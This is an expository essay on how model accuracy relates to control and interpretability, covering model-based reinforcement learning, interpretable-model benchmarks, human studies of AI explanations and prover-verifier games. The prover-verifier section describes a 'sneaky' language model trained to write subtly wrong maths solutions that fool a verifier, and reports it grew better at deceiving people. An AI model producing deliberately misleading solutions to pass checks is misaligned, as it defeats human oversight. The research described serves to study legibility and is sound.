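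The usual explanation is that a model's errors matter only in the states the controller reaches. Suppose a navigation app compares 100 routes, the fastest of which takes 20 minutes. Its model is right about 99 routes but predicts 10 minutes for one that takes 60. The average error is only half a minute, yet the app sends every driver down the 60-minute route. With a model that overestimates every route by five minutes, the app would always pick the fastest route, even though the average error is ten times larger. Planning makes the problem worse because a planner favors options whose value the model overestimates.

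The explanation needs one correction, because a model's errors matter wherever they change the controller's choice, including in places the controller wrongly avoids. If a model wrongly predicts 90 minutes for the fastest route, the driver will never take it and will spend longer on a slower one.

A sufficiently accurate model does guarantee good control, but the standard is very high. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a bound on the gap between the total reward that a model predicts, $J_{\hat M}$, and the reward that the agent actually gets, $J_M$. If the agent acts as it did when it collected the training data, the bound is

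$$|J_{\hat M} - J_M| \le \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step, $\gamma$ is the weight given to each step relative to the one before, and $\varepsilon$ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the bound is 140, which is useless because the total reward can't exceed 100. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 1 would require an $\varepsilon$ of about five billionths.

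### Remedies that change what the model is for

Lambert and colleagues tried giving more weight to training data near the best path. This helped the cart learn from small data sets, but it requires knowing the best path in advance. Wei and colleagues reviewed 46 papers on the problem and sorted the remedies into four groups:

- Distribution correction adjusts for training data that came from an inaccurate model or from an older way of acting.
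- Control as inference treats learning the model and choosing actions as one problem in probability.
- Value equivalence looks for a model that gives the right long-term rewards, even if its other predictions are wrong.
- Differentiable planning makes the planner part of the training, so that the results of its choices can correct the model.

Some remedies deliberately make a model less faithful. In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) train the model and the agent towards a single goal. In the simpler version of their method, the ideal model multiplies the true probability of each course of events by its reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If two courses are equally likely and earn rewards of 1 and 3, the model gives them probabilities of 25% and 75%. This bias towards high rewards can help the agent explore, and a correction to the rewards keeps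 the agent from overestimating its results. But anyone who read the model as a description of the world would wrongly conclude that the better outcome was three times as likely as the worse one.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has found the same mismatch in newer systems. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) reports that in *LunarLander*, a simulated landing task, a model's predictions kept improving during training while the reward sometimes peaked and then collapsed. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two methods whose models were about equally accurate. Planning with the model improved one method on nearly all tasks and consistently made the other worse.

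Video models, which generate what a robot would see after an action, have a similar problem. In *World-in-World*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that attractive video did not ensure success. In a task of identifying partly hidden objects in simulated buildings, an agent succeeded 50% of the time without a video model and 58% with a 14-billion-parameter one. Training that model further on actions and the views that followed them raised the agent's success rate to 63%. With a model about a ninth of the size, given the same kind of training, the rate was 61%.

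Zhang and colleagues concluded that controllability matters more than visual quality. However, they measured controllability by comparing the predicted views with the true ones, so their measure captures how faithfully a model predicts the effects of actions. Their result therefore suggests that this kind of faithfulness helps control. *WanderBench* (2026) uses "control" differently, to mean how well a video model follows commands to move the camera. Across eight models, those with better control tended to have worse picture quality.

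Objective mismatch sometimes has little effect. *Precision at Speed* (2026) trained models of a hydraulic excavator for three objectives and then used each model for all three. On ordinary targets, every combination of model and objective had an average error of about a centimetre, and the models differed only in the most demanding test. All three objectives involved following a path, so they probably required accuracy in similar places.

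### Surrogates for slow simulations

Engineers also use models to imitate simulations that are too slow to run repeatedly. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) defines a surrogate in this sense as an emulator that learns to predict a simulation's outputs from its inputs. It is built for speed and may be harder to understand than the simulation, because it hides the mechanism and adds its own errors.

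A faster model can still improve control, because it lets a controller compare more plans. In World-in-World, increasing the average number of simulated futures from 3 to 11 per attempt raised one model's success rate from 53% to 61%. When there is little time to decide, a controller might therefore do better with a faster, slightly less faithful surrogate than with the simulation the surrogate imitates.

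A surrogate can also be a short equation. In *SINDy-RL*, Zolman, Fasel and colleagues (2024) trained agents inside such equations, called SINDy models. They report that the agents performed about as well as leading neural-network methods with far fewer trials in the full environment.

### Targets that have short equations

All four of Kaiser and colleagues' systems obey equations made of products of at most three variables, which is the kind of equation SINDy searches for. In the epidemic example, Fasel and colleagues also gave SINDy the true rates of change. These tests show that a short model can predict well, control well and run quickly when the system has a short equation, but they cannot show how many real systems have one. Zolman and colleagues say that most physical systems have relatively few terms in their equations, but that may not be true of an economy or a brain.

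Kaiser and colleagues hid some of the HIV variables from SINDy, which left no short equation to recover. Most selections of variables led to poor models with many terms. One selection worked, although it left out two kinds of immune cell that kill infected cells. The resulting model made up for the missing immune cells with a natural death rate for infected cells of 0.90 instead of 0.2. The controller still brought about recovery and scored only slightly worse on the control objective, but the equation would have misled readers into thinking that infected cells die on their own more than four times as fast as they do.

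## Benchmark comparisons of simple and complex predictive models

Real data sets rarely come with known equations, so researchers usually can't check whether a short model matches the true equation. They can still fit simple and complex models to the same data and compare their predictions. Many people expect the complex models to predict more accurately, and the US defence research agency DARPA once illustrated this belief with a chart of accuracy against explainability. Rudin (2018) points out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that the chart is not based on data and its axes have no units.

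A benchmark replaces the chart with measurements. Researchers split a table of past cases, such as loan applicants, into two parts, fit every model to one part and count its errors on the other. The simple models, often called white boxes, are usually short rule lists, small decision trees, and linear or additive models. An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

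A person can study one curve at a time. The complex models, or black boxes, include neural networks, random forests (which combine the predictions of hundreds of trees) and boosted trees (in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones).

### The cost of comprehensibility

Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2022) compared simple "white-box" models with complex "black-box" models on 90 data sets, each with a yes-or-no outcome to predict. The white boxes were limited to seven rules, seven coefficients or, for trees, seven endpoints. The black boxes were neural networks, random forests and support vector machines, along with any rule sets, linear models and trees with more than 50 rules, coefficients or endpoints.

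They scored each model with the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the positive cases and raises few false alarms. Their "cost of comprehensibility" compares the best model of each kind:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{F_{\text{black}} - F_{\text{white}}}{\max(F_{\text{black}}, F_{\text{white}})}$$

If the best black box scores 0.90 and the best white box 0.87, the relative loss in score from using the white box is 0.03/0.90, or about 3%. The loss is negative if the white box does better.

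The best black box was more accurate than the white box on 62 of the 90 data sets, or 69%. The difference in accuracy was small on most data sets, but the black box was far more accurate on a few, and the white box was far more accurate on a few others. INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, an article for managers about the study, reports that a white box could be used on almost 70% of the data sets without sacrificing accuracy. That is true only if small losses are ignored, since the white box matched or beat the black box on just 28 data sets.

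Some of the black boxes' narrow wins may be due to chance. The researchers picked the best black box and the best white box by their scores on the test data, choosing from up to six kinds of black box but only three kinds of white box. Because scores vary by chance, the best of six will tend to be higher than the best of three even if all the models are equally accurate.

The researchers also trained white boxes to imitate the best black box's predictions instead of the recorded outcomes. On data sets where the black box had outperformed the white boxes, these imitators were on average more accurate than white boxes trained on the outcomes, perhaps because the black box had filtered out some errors in the data. So some of the original white boxes were not on the frontier, and part of their apparent loss of accuracy came from their training method.

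### The price of interpretability

A limit of seven parts gives only one point on the frontier. Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, define the whole curve as

$$\min_{m} \; c(m) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{L}(m) \le \ell$$

Here $c(m)$ is the error of model $m$, $\mathcal{L}(m)$ measures how hard it is to interpret, and $\ell$ is the limit on that difficulty. The limit's effect is measured as the extra error compared with the best model that has no limit. Rao's curve for explanations has the same form, but Bertsimas and colleagues replace Kolmogorov complexity with things a computer can count, such as coefficients or the splits in a tree.

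Their toy example predicts a child's age from height and weight, which have a correlation of 0.9. The best model with both inputs is $2.12 \times \text{height} - 0.94 \times \text{weight}$, in standardised units, and has a mean squared error of 0.25. From these figures, the error for any coefficients $a$ on height and $b$ on weight is

$$0.25 + (a - 2.12)^2 + (b + 0.94)^2 + 1.8\,(a - 2.12)(b + 0.94)$$

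Minimising this for each number of coefficients gives the frontier.

| Coefficients | Best model | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Same age for every child | 2.04 |
| 1 | 1.27 × height | 0.42 |
| 2 | 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight | 0.25 |

Dropping weight raises the error by 0.17, and dropping height as well raises it by another 1.62. Bertsimas and colleagues give an error of 1.13 for the one-coefficient model because they keep the height coefficient at 2.12, to model a person who reads the full equation one term at a time. Someone who read the weight term first would start with $-0.94 \times \text{weight}$, which has an error of 4.74. This is worse than no model because heavier children are usually older.

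"The Price of Interpretability" concludes that counting a model's parts is not enough to measure its interpretability, and proposes measures that also favor models that are roughly right at each step of reading. The accuracy lost by choosing a more interpretable model therefore depends on the measure used, and any such measure is a guess about how people read models.

### Asking people which models they understand

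*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) measured both the accuracy of models and people's understanding of them on two tasks. One was to predict which Portuguese students would fail their final year, so that a school could offer them tutoring. The other was to predict which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide which to inspect.

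They assumed that the school and the assessors could act on only a quarter of cases, so besides accuracy they measured precision, the share of correct predictions among the quarter of cases that a model ranked highest.

| Model | Students: accuracy | Students: precision | Houses: accuracy | Houses: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 89% | 77% | 89% | 85% |
| Random forest | 87% | 70% | 89% | 78% |
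| Logistic regression | 88% | 77% | 88% | 75% |
| Decision tree | 82% | 58% | 86% | 78% |

The best black box led by only one percentage point in accuracy on each task, but by seven points in precision on the housing task. If assessors inspected a quarter of the 21,613 houses, that lead in precision would mean about 380 more correct choices. Reporting only accuracy would have hidden most of this difference.

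The researchers then recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in real estate. Each person saw one black box and one simple model, predicted each model's output for a student or house, and named the model's most important input. The researchers found no significant difference between black boxes and simple models on either task, and people rated the simple models as more confusing. Many people who saw a decision tree chose the input at the top as the most important, whether or not it was.

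This is weaker evidence against a trade-off than it seems. Each participant answered only one yes-or-no prediction question per model, and could often get it right by guessing which students would really fail. The study also used the random forest as its black box, not XGBoost. On the housing data, the forest had the same precision as the decision tree, so the study did not test how well people understood XGBoost, the model with the seven-point advantage.

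Decision trees can be hard to interpret for a logical reason. *No silver bullet* argues that people generally can't find explanations that are both correct and free of irrelevant conditions just by inspecting a tree. Suppose a tree predicts yes if $x_1 = 1$, and otherwise predicts yes only if $x_2 = 1$. For a case with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, the path through the tree tests both inputs, but $x_2 = 1$ is enough to guarantee a yes. In a large tree, most of the conditions on a path may be irrelevant in this way.

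### Rudin's argument and the Rashomon set

Rudin calls it a myth that models must sacrifice accuracy to be interpretable. Her claim mainly concerns tables whose columns have natural meanings, such as age or number of past crimes. She argues that simple and complex models usually perform about equally well on such data with properly prepared inputs.

Cynthia Rudin's experience with New York City's electrical grid suggests that readable models can lead to better predictions. Her team was trying to predict failures from messy records, some from the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Interpreting the results helped the team find mistakes in the data and false assumptions, and correcting these improved accuracy much more, a benefit that a benchmark with fixed data can't measure.

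Complex models may also lose accuracy in use because they need more inputs. COMPAS, the program that courts use to predict rearrest, needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, the chance of at least one error in a form with 130 entries is $1 - 0.99^{130}$, or about 73%. The chance is about 2% for Rudin's three-rule alternative, which needs only two inputs.

A more general argument starts from the Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, defines it as all the models whose error is within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best:

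$$\mathcal{H}_A = \{h \in \mathcal{H} : L(h) \le L(h^*) + \varepsilon\}$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ contains every model under consideration, $L$ is the error and $h^*$ is the best model. Requiring interpretability increases the error by more than $\varepsilon$ only if no interpretable model belongs to this set. Rudin argues that the set is often large, so it probably contains a simple model.

Suppose, for example, that there are 500 simple models, each with the same independent chance $r$ of being in the set of good-enough models. The chance that the set contains at least one of them is $1 - (1-r)^{500}$. This is 99% if 1% of all models are good enough, but 0.5% if only one in 100,000 is. The calculation assumes that simple models are as likely to be good as any others. If they all miss the same important pattern, the set could be huge and still contain none of them. This may have happened on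 the few data sets where Goethals and colleagues found that simple models performed much worse than complex ones.

### Noise

Noise, meaning variation in outcomes that the inputs can't explain, tends to make the Rashomon set larger. Suppose that a true rule determines each yes-or-no outcome, but chance then flips a share $q$ of them. A model that disagrees with the true rule on a share $e$ of cases will be wrong about the recorded outcomes in a share

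$$q + e\,(1 - 2q)$$

Without noise, a model that matches the rule generating the outcomes has an error rate of 0%, and a model that disagrees with that rule on 10% of cases has an error rate of 10%. If chance flips 30% of outcomes, their error rates become 30% and 34%, so the gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 4. More models then fall within any given margin of the best model's error rate.

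Complex models can also fit noise, as overlong equations do. Goethals and colleagues found that black boxes tended to outperform white boxes by less on data with more irrelevant information, which hurt black boxes more. The gap was larger on data in which no straight boundary separates the yes cases from the no cases.

The interpretation of the smaller gap depends on the source of the noise. If the outcomes themselves are partly random, a simple model does give up little accuracy. But if the flips are recording errors, the benchmark understates the loss of accuracy. In the example, the simple model would still mispredict 10% of the real outcomes, not 4%.

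### The work of finding a simple model

In *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) object that Rudin gives no independent reason to think that Rashomon sets are usually large or that large ones contain simple models. Like Lipton, they note that large decision trees are hard to understand.

A good simple model can be hard to find even when one exists. Finding the best decision tree is an NP-hard problem, so no known method is fast on every large case. Preparing meaningful inputs, as Rudin's team did in New York, also takes time and expertise. Crook and colleagues therefore treat time as a third dimension of the trade-off. A developer may have to choose between accuracy and explainability when time is fixed, but might improve both with more time.

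*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi et al., 2026) provides some evidence of the work involved in building interpretable models. The study tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real data sets, without comparing them with black boxes. Methods that explicitly search for a small model took significantly longer to train. When the task was to predict a number, additive models and symbolic regression were consistently among the best. For yes-or-no questions, no method was reliably best, and the researchers couldn't predict from a data set's properties which would perform best, so a developer may have to try several.

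Crook and colleagues add that a fair comparison would give developers the same amount of time to explain a black box. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) offers a partial comparison, scoring models by AUC, the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one. The black box reached 0.917 and an additive model 0.900, so the additive model ranked about 17 fewer pairs in every 1,000 correctly. The paper concludes that using a black box with explanations kept the extra accuracy and lost little of what the additive model would have shown.

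The case for simple models is weaker for images and text. A single pixel means nothing alone, and people who can easily recognise a dog can't write a rule for doing so in terms of pixels. Crook and colleagues point out that researchers spent decades designing inputs for such tasks by hand, and that networks that learned their own inputs did much better. They think the simplest explanation is that these tasks depend on patterns too complex for simple models. For images, Rudin instead proposes training networks to be interpretable.

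### Foundation models for tables

Most of the evidence for Rudin's claim predates foundation models for tables, which are large networks trained in advance on many tables, often artificial ones. The network takes the labelled rows of a new table as context and predicts the missing labels without further training, so there is no separate model of that table to read.

These models have advanced quickly on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 data sets that its maintainers keep updating. When Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *TabArena*, foundation models led on small data sets, but boosted trees were still strong competitors overall. In October 2026, *Thinking in Depth* (2026) gave the foundation model TabFM a rating of 1,883 and LightGBM, a leading version of boosted trees, 1,483. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which a model rated $\Delta$ points higher should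 win on a share

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

of comparisons. A gap of 400 points means about ten wins for every loss.

Ratings from different papers aren't comparable, because they depend on which other models were included. TabPFN-3, another foundation model, is rated 1,729 in *Thinking in Depth* but 1,626 in *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The foundation model presented in *TabAbax* ranked 11th of 99 methods, 50 points ahead of TabPFN-3.

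Foundation models now beat boosted trees more often than they did in 2025. But Elo ratings measure how often a model wins, not by how much. A model that was better by a thousandth on every data set would win every time, so the ratings can't show whether the loss in predictive performance from choosing a simple model has grown.

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, measured the gap by using ten models to identify which of 442,067 Americans in a health survey had ever had a heart attack. One of the models was an explainable boosting machine, an additive model that also includes curves for some pairs of inputs.

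| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| TabICL (foundation model) | 0.8440 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8439 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.8430 |
| Logistic regression | 0.8405 |
| TabPFN v2 (foundation model) | 0.8395 |

The explainable boosting machine scored only 0.001 below the best model. It took 0.1 seconds to make predictions for 88,413 people, while TabICL took 19 minutes. The choice of inputs mattered far more than the choice of model. A previous diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan often result from a heart diagnosis, and removing these two inputs lowered every model's score by about 0.05.

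This is good evidence that the gap hasn't widened for this kind of data, but it is only one survey, and stronger foundation models than TabICL and TabPFN v2 now exist. Whether the gap has widened for less noisy data is an open question. The simple model was also not simple by Goethals and colleagues' standard. With 37 inputs, it had dozens of curves, which a person could examine one by one but not keep in mind together.

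### Control

These benchmarks compare accuracy with comprehensibility, but nearly all leave out control. They score predictions about cases in which nobody acted on the model's advice. As in the asthma and pneumonia example, a good predictor can be a bad guide to treatment. Chest scans can predict heart attacks because doctors order them for people with heart disease, but cancelling the scans would not prevent any heart attacks.

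A less accurate model may also lead to better decisions. Fazelpour argues that a less accurate model need not make people's decisions worse, because they combine its output with other information. For example, COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current crime is, so judges have to allow for this themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know about this omission, which they could see at once in a transparent model.

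Bin Tareaf and colleagues tested one form of control over the model itself. With a single threshold for raising an alarm, the explainable boosting machine detected 89% of men's past heart attacks but only 75% of women's. Over repeated runs, the gap averaged 12.8 percentage points. Deleting every term that included sex left a gap of 4.3 points, because other inputs were partial proxies for sex. Editing those terms and adjusting the baseline for each sex reduced the gap to 1.0 point. But setting separate thresholds for men and women reduced the gap in XGBoost, a black box, to 1.1 points, so the readable model was no easier to correct by this measure. The researchers had decided in advance to look for a gap between the sexes, so their study does not show whether readable models help people notice faults that nobody has pointed out, which would require experiments with people.

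## Experiments on whether understanding helps people correct errors

The pneumonia model that Lipton described is the best-known case in which reading a model helped people find a fault. It came from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks were the project's most accurate models. On one data set, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

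The team also trained a less accurate model made of readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of death. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers asked the project's doctors about this rule. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real because these patients received extra care. The researchers concluded that the networks must have learned the same pattern.

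The team knew several ways to remove the asthma error from a network, such as retraining it without asthma patients. But they decided not to use the networks on patients, because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. If pregnant women had also received better care, for instance, a network might have recommended sending them home. The team chose logistic regression instead and accepted its lower accuracy.

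The readable rules exposed a problem in the data that affected every model. People can use a simple model to check an opaque one in this way, but only for patterns that both models have learned.

### Removing the asthma term

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to data from 14,199 of the project's patients. The model had a curve for each of 46 inputs and a term for each of ten pairs of inputs.

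| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.854 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |

On these patients, the readable additive model was more accurate than the trees and the forest. The networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 here, so the additive model came close to them too. Caruana and colleagues did not report its performance on the data set where the network led by 0.09.

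The additive model also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone looking through its terms could see this and change it. The terms add up to the log odds of death. Suppose a typical patient has log odds of −2.2, which is a 10% risk, and having asthma adds −0.3, which lowers the risk to 7.6%. Deleting the asthma term brings the risk back to 10%. That is still too low if asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so a doctor might change the term to +0.5, which gives 15%. Choosing the right number takes medical knowledge, because the data mostly show what happens to asthma patients in intensive care.

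Deleting the asthma term might not remove the whole effect, because other inputs, such as wheezing, could partly stand in for asthma. Other inputs partly stood in for sex in Bin Tareaf and colleagues' heart-attack model.

Caruana and colleagues also found faults that nobody had pointed out. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, which the original project had missed. Perhaps these patients also got faster care. The odd shape of the heart rate curve led the researchers to discover that the data contained no rates between 40 and 120. Someone had apparently recorded all normal rates as zero.

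This case history is good evidence that experts can find faults by reading a model, but it is not an experiment. No second team searched for faults in an opaque model of the same patients, and nobody tested the repaired model in a hospital.

### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

People sometimes choose a readable model even when it is less accurate. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* reports that a large insurance company chose less accurate rules over a neural network from IBM because its staff could relate to the rules more. Such a preference does not show that readable models lead to better decisions.

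Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Its simplest version was

$$\text{price in dollars} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000$$

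Each participant saw a model with either two or eight inputs, and its coefficients were either visible or hidden. The four versions gave the same rounded predictions for all but one apartment, so almost any difference in people's behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. For each of 12 apartments, those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw the prediction, and then estimated the real price.

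People who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. Those who saw the eight-input formula guessed worse than people who saw no formula.

Understanding the model didn't make people follow it more closely. On ordinary apartments, people with the visible two-input model gave estimates about as far from its predictions as people with the hidden eight-input model did from theirs. On average, they would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's prediction.

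The last apartment tested whether people could catch a large mistake. It had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, so the formula priced it at $1,516,000, far too much for a one-bedroom apartment. People who could see the coefficients stayed closer to this price than people who couldn't. For a less unusual apartment, with two bathrooms, the researchers found no significant difference in how far people departed from the model. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the national median, gave similar results.

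The researchers suspected that information overload was one cause, since people studying the coefficients might not notice the strange layout. Another possible cause was that people stuck close to their own guess of what the model would predict. Those who knew the formula correctly guessed that the model would predict a high price. Those who didn't know it apparently assumed that the model would account for the layout, so they guessed a lower price. This assumption was wrong, but it may have helped them estimate the apartment's value.

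Two more experiments helped distinguish between these explanations. When 1,000 people had to estimate every price before seeing the model, visible coefficients no longer did harm. In the last experiment, 800 people estimated prices without first guessing the model's prediction, and the harm returned, so those guesses can't be the whole explanation. The harm essentially disappeared when the researchers added a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. This fits the overload explanation but doesn't prove it, since the warning would help people who had missed the layout for any reason.

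Anyone who knows the formula can work out that the model will output $1.5 million. To recognise the mistake, they also need some idea of what the apartment is worth, which the formula doesn't provide. The usual test of comprehensibility, whether people can predict a model's output, therefore doesn't measure whether they can correct it.

### Explanations in human-AI teams

In the house-price study, people working with the model had an average error of $232,000, compared with $331,000 for people alone and $200,000 for the model alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found the same ranking in earlier studies that had reported benefits from explanations. When the AI is much better than the people using it, anything that makes people trust it more will improve their results, even if it doesn't help them spot errors.

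Bansal and colleagues therefore selected questions on which an AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 participants to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school entrance exam. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence level. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted the most influential words in a review or gave a short written argument for an answer.

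On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation of the answer were right 88% of the time. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks, even when a person had written them.

For a yes-or-no question, the team's accuracy is

$$p\,s + (1-p)(1-w)$$

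where $p$ is the AI's accuracy, $s$ is the share of its right answers that people accept, and $w$ is the share of its wrong answers that they accept. Suppose $p$ is 0.84 and people accept 95% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones. The team is then right 88.6% of the time. If an explanation raises these shares to 96% and 50%, accuracy is still 88.6%. People already accept most of the right answers, so there is little to gain there and more to lose on the wrong ones.

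Bansal and colleagues found that, overall, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. When the AI was wrong about a book review, however, people did better with an explanation, possibly because most of its mistakes there were easy to see.

Fluent explanations written by language models have not solved the problem. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that such explanations made people rely on the AI more without making them more accurate. Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation, though their confidence had risen. The reported statistics imply a sample of only about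 27, so the study could have missed a small benefit.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations helped people use advice better, but did not show that they helped people catch errors. Explanations raised the rate at which people either accepted right advice or rejected wrong advice by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. This gain came from accepting right advice more often. People rejected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

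Access to the facts behind an answer may be more useful than understanding the AI's reasoning. Participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) overwhelmingly chose the underlying evidence as their most useful source of information, whether the AI was right or wrong. Evidence lets a person check an answer without knowing how the AI reached it.

### Training a model to write checkable solutions

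A written solution to a maths problem can also be checked in this way. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, call reasoning legible if it is clear and easy to check. A legible solution need not describe how the model really found the answer. They trained a large language model, the prover, to write solutions that a much smaller one, the verifier, could check:

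1. The verifier learns to score solutions to grade-school maths problems, using examples whose correctness is known.
2. The prover receives instructions to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". The helpful prover earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and the sneaky prover for incorrect ones.
3. The prover's new solutions join the training data, a fresh verifier learns from them, and the process repeats.

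The sneaky solutions force each new verifier to look for subtler errors. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. An early sneaky solution included the error 5 × 9 = 36. A later one gave Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 instead of 9. The rest of its arithmetic was correct, so the father's age came out as 75 instead of 45.

The method worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in training. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions turned into repetitive nonsense. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool.

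OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports a test of whether people could also check the solutions. Seventy-five people had 45 seconds to judge each one and made 15,983 judgements in total. The test compared the helpful prover with a model trained only to get the right answer. That model became very accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several ways and later wrote largely unintelligible text. People made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones.

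People judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately over successive rounds. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as those of the original model, which had learned from human-written solutions, and it solved many more problems than the original did. But its accuracy had risen only half as much as that of the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax.

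The evidence on deliberately misleading solutions is weaker because it comes from a ten-person pilot study that the researchers consider potentially flawed. Participants got worse at spotting the errors as the sneaky prover improved, so the training also produced a model that was better at deceiving them.

### Reducing the legibility tax

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overstated the tax, because the prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to justify it. They suggested using a separate model for each job. Kim and Lee did this in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), using a solver trained only for correct answers and a translator that rewrites its solutions for a verifier.

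| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, trained much as in the earlier study | 22.3% |

The single prover lost about 35 percentage points, compared with the 20 that Kim and Lee report for the original experiment. The translator nearly eliminated the loss. The single prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which may explain some of its loss.

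Kim and Lee found that the translations became shorter and more structured, but they did not ask people to judge them. If people do find the translations easy to check, then accuracy fell because a single text had to both solve the problem and be easy to check, not because accuracy and legibility really conflict.

Kim and Lee count the translator's output as faithful if it ends with the solver's answer, as 99.8% of translations did, but the steps before the answer can be completely different from the solver's. A person could use the translation to reject a wrong answer without learning why the solver got it wrong.

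### Which kind of understanding helps

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used the transparency of their model to design the experiment. They could see that it added $350,000 for every bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so they knew that a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms would expose a fault. They note that such a case would have been harder to find with a black box. However, showing participants the same coefficients made them less likely to correct for the fault.

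Like Caruana's team, the researchers were looking for faults in the whole model, and they had time to do it. Participants, however, had to price one apartment after another and could override a prediction but not change the formula. Understanding a model's general rules seems to help people find and fix systematic faults before anyone uses it. To catch a single wrong answer, people benefit more from a warning about an unusual case or from reasoning they can check themselves.

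The evidence for the second claim is stronger because it comes from randomised experiments, though mostly with laypeople. The evidence for the first claim comes from experts describing their own work. A direct test would put the same faults in a readable model and an opaque one.

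## Neuroscience: predicting and steering brains without understanding them

Experts could find faults in the pneumonia model because they could read its terms. Neuroscientists can't read a brain that way, so they record its activity, damage parts of it and look for patterns. They rarely know whether the resulting explanations are right. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried the field's standard methods on a system engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 chip, which ran the Apple I computer and, in an almost identical version, Atari's game console.

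Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. A simulation based on this wiring diagram runs the original video games and gives the state of every transistor at every moment. Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours and recorded its activity as each game started.

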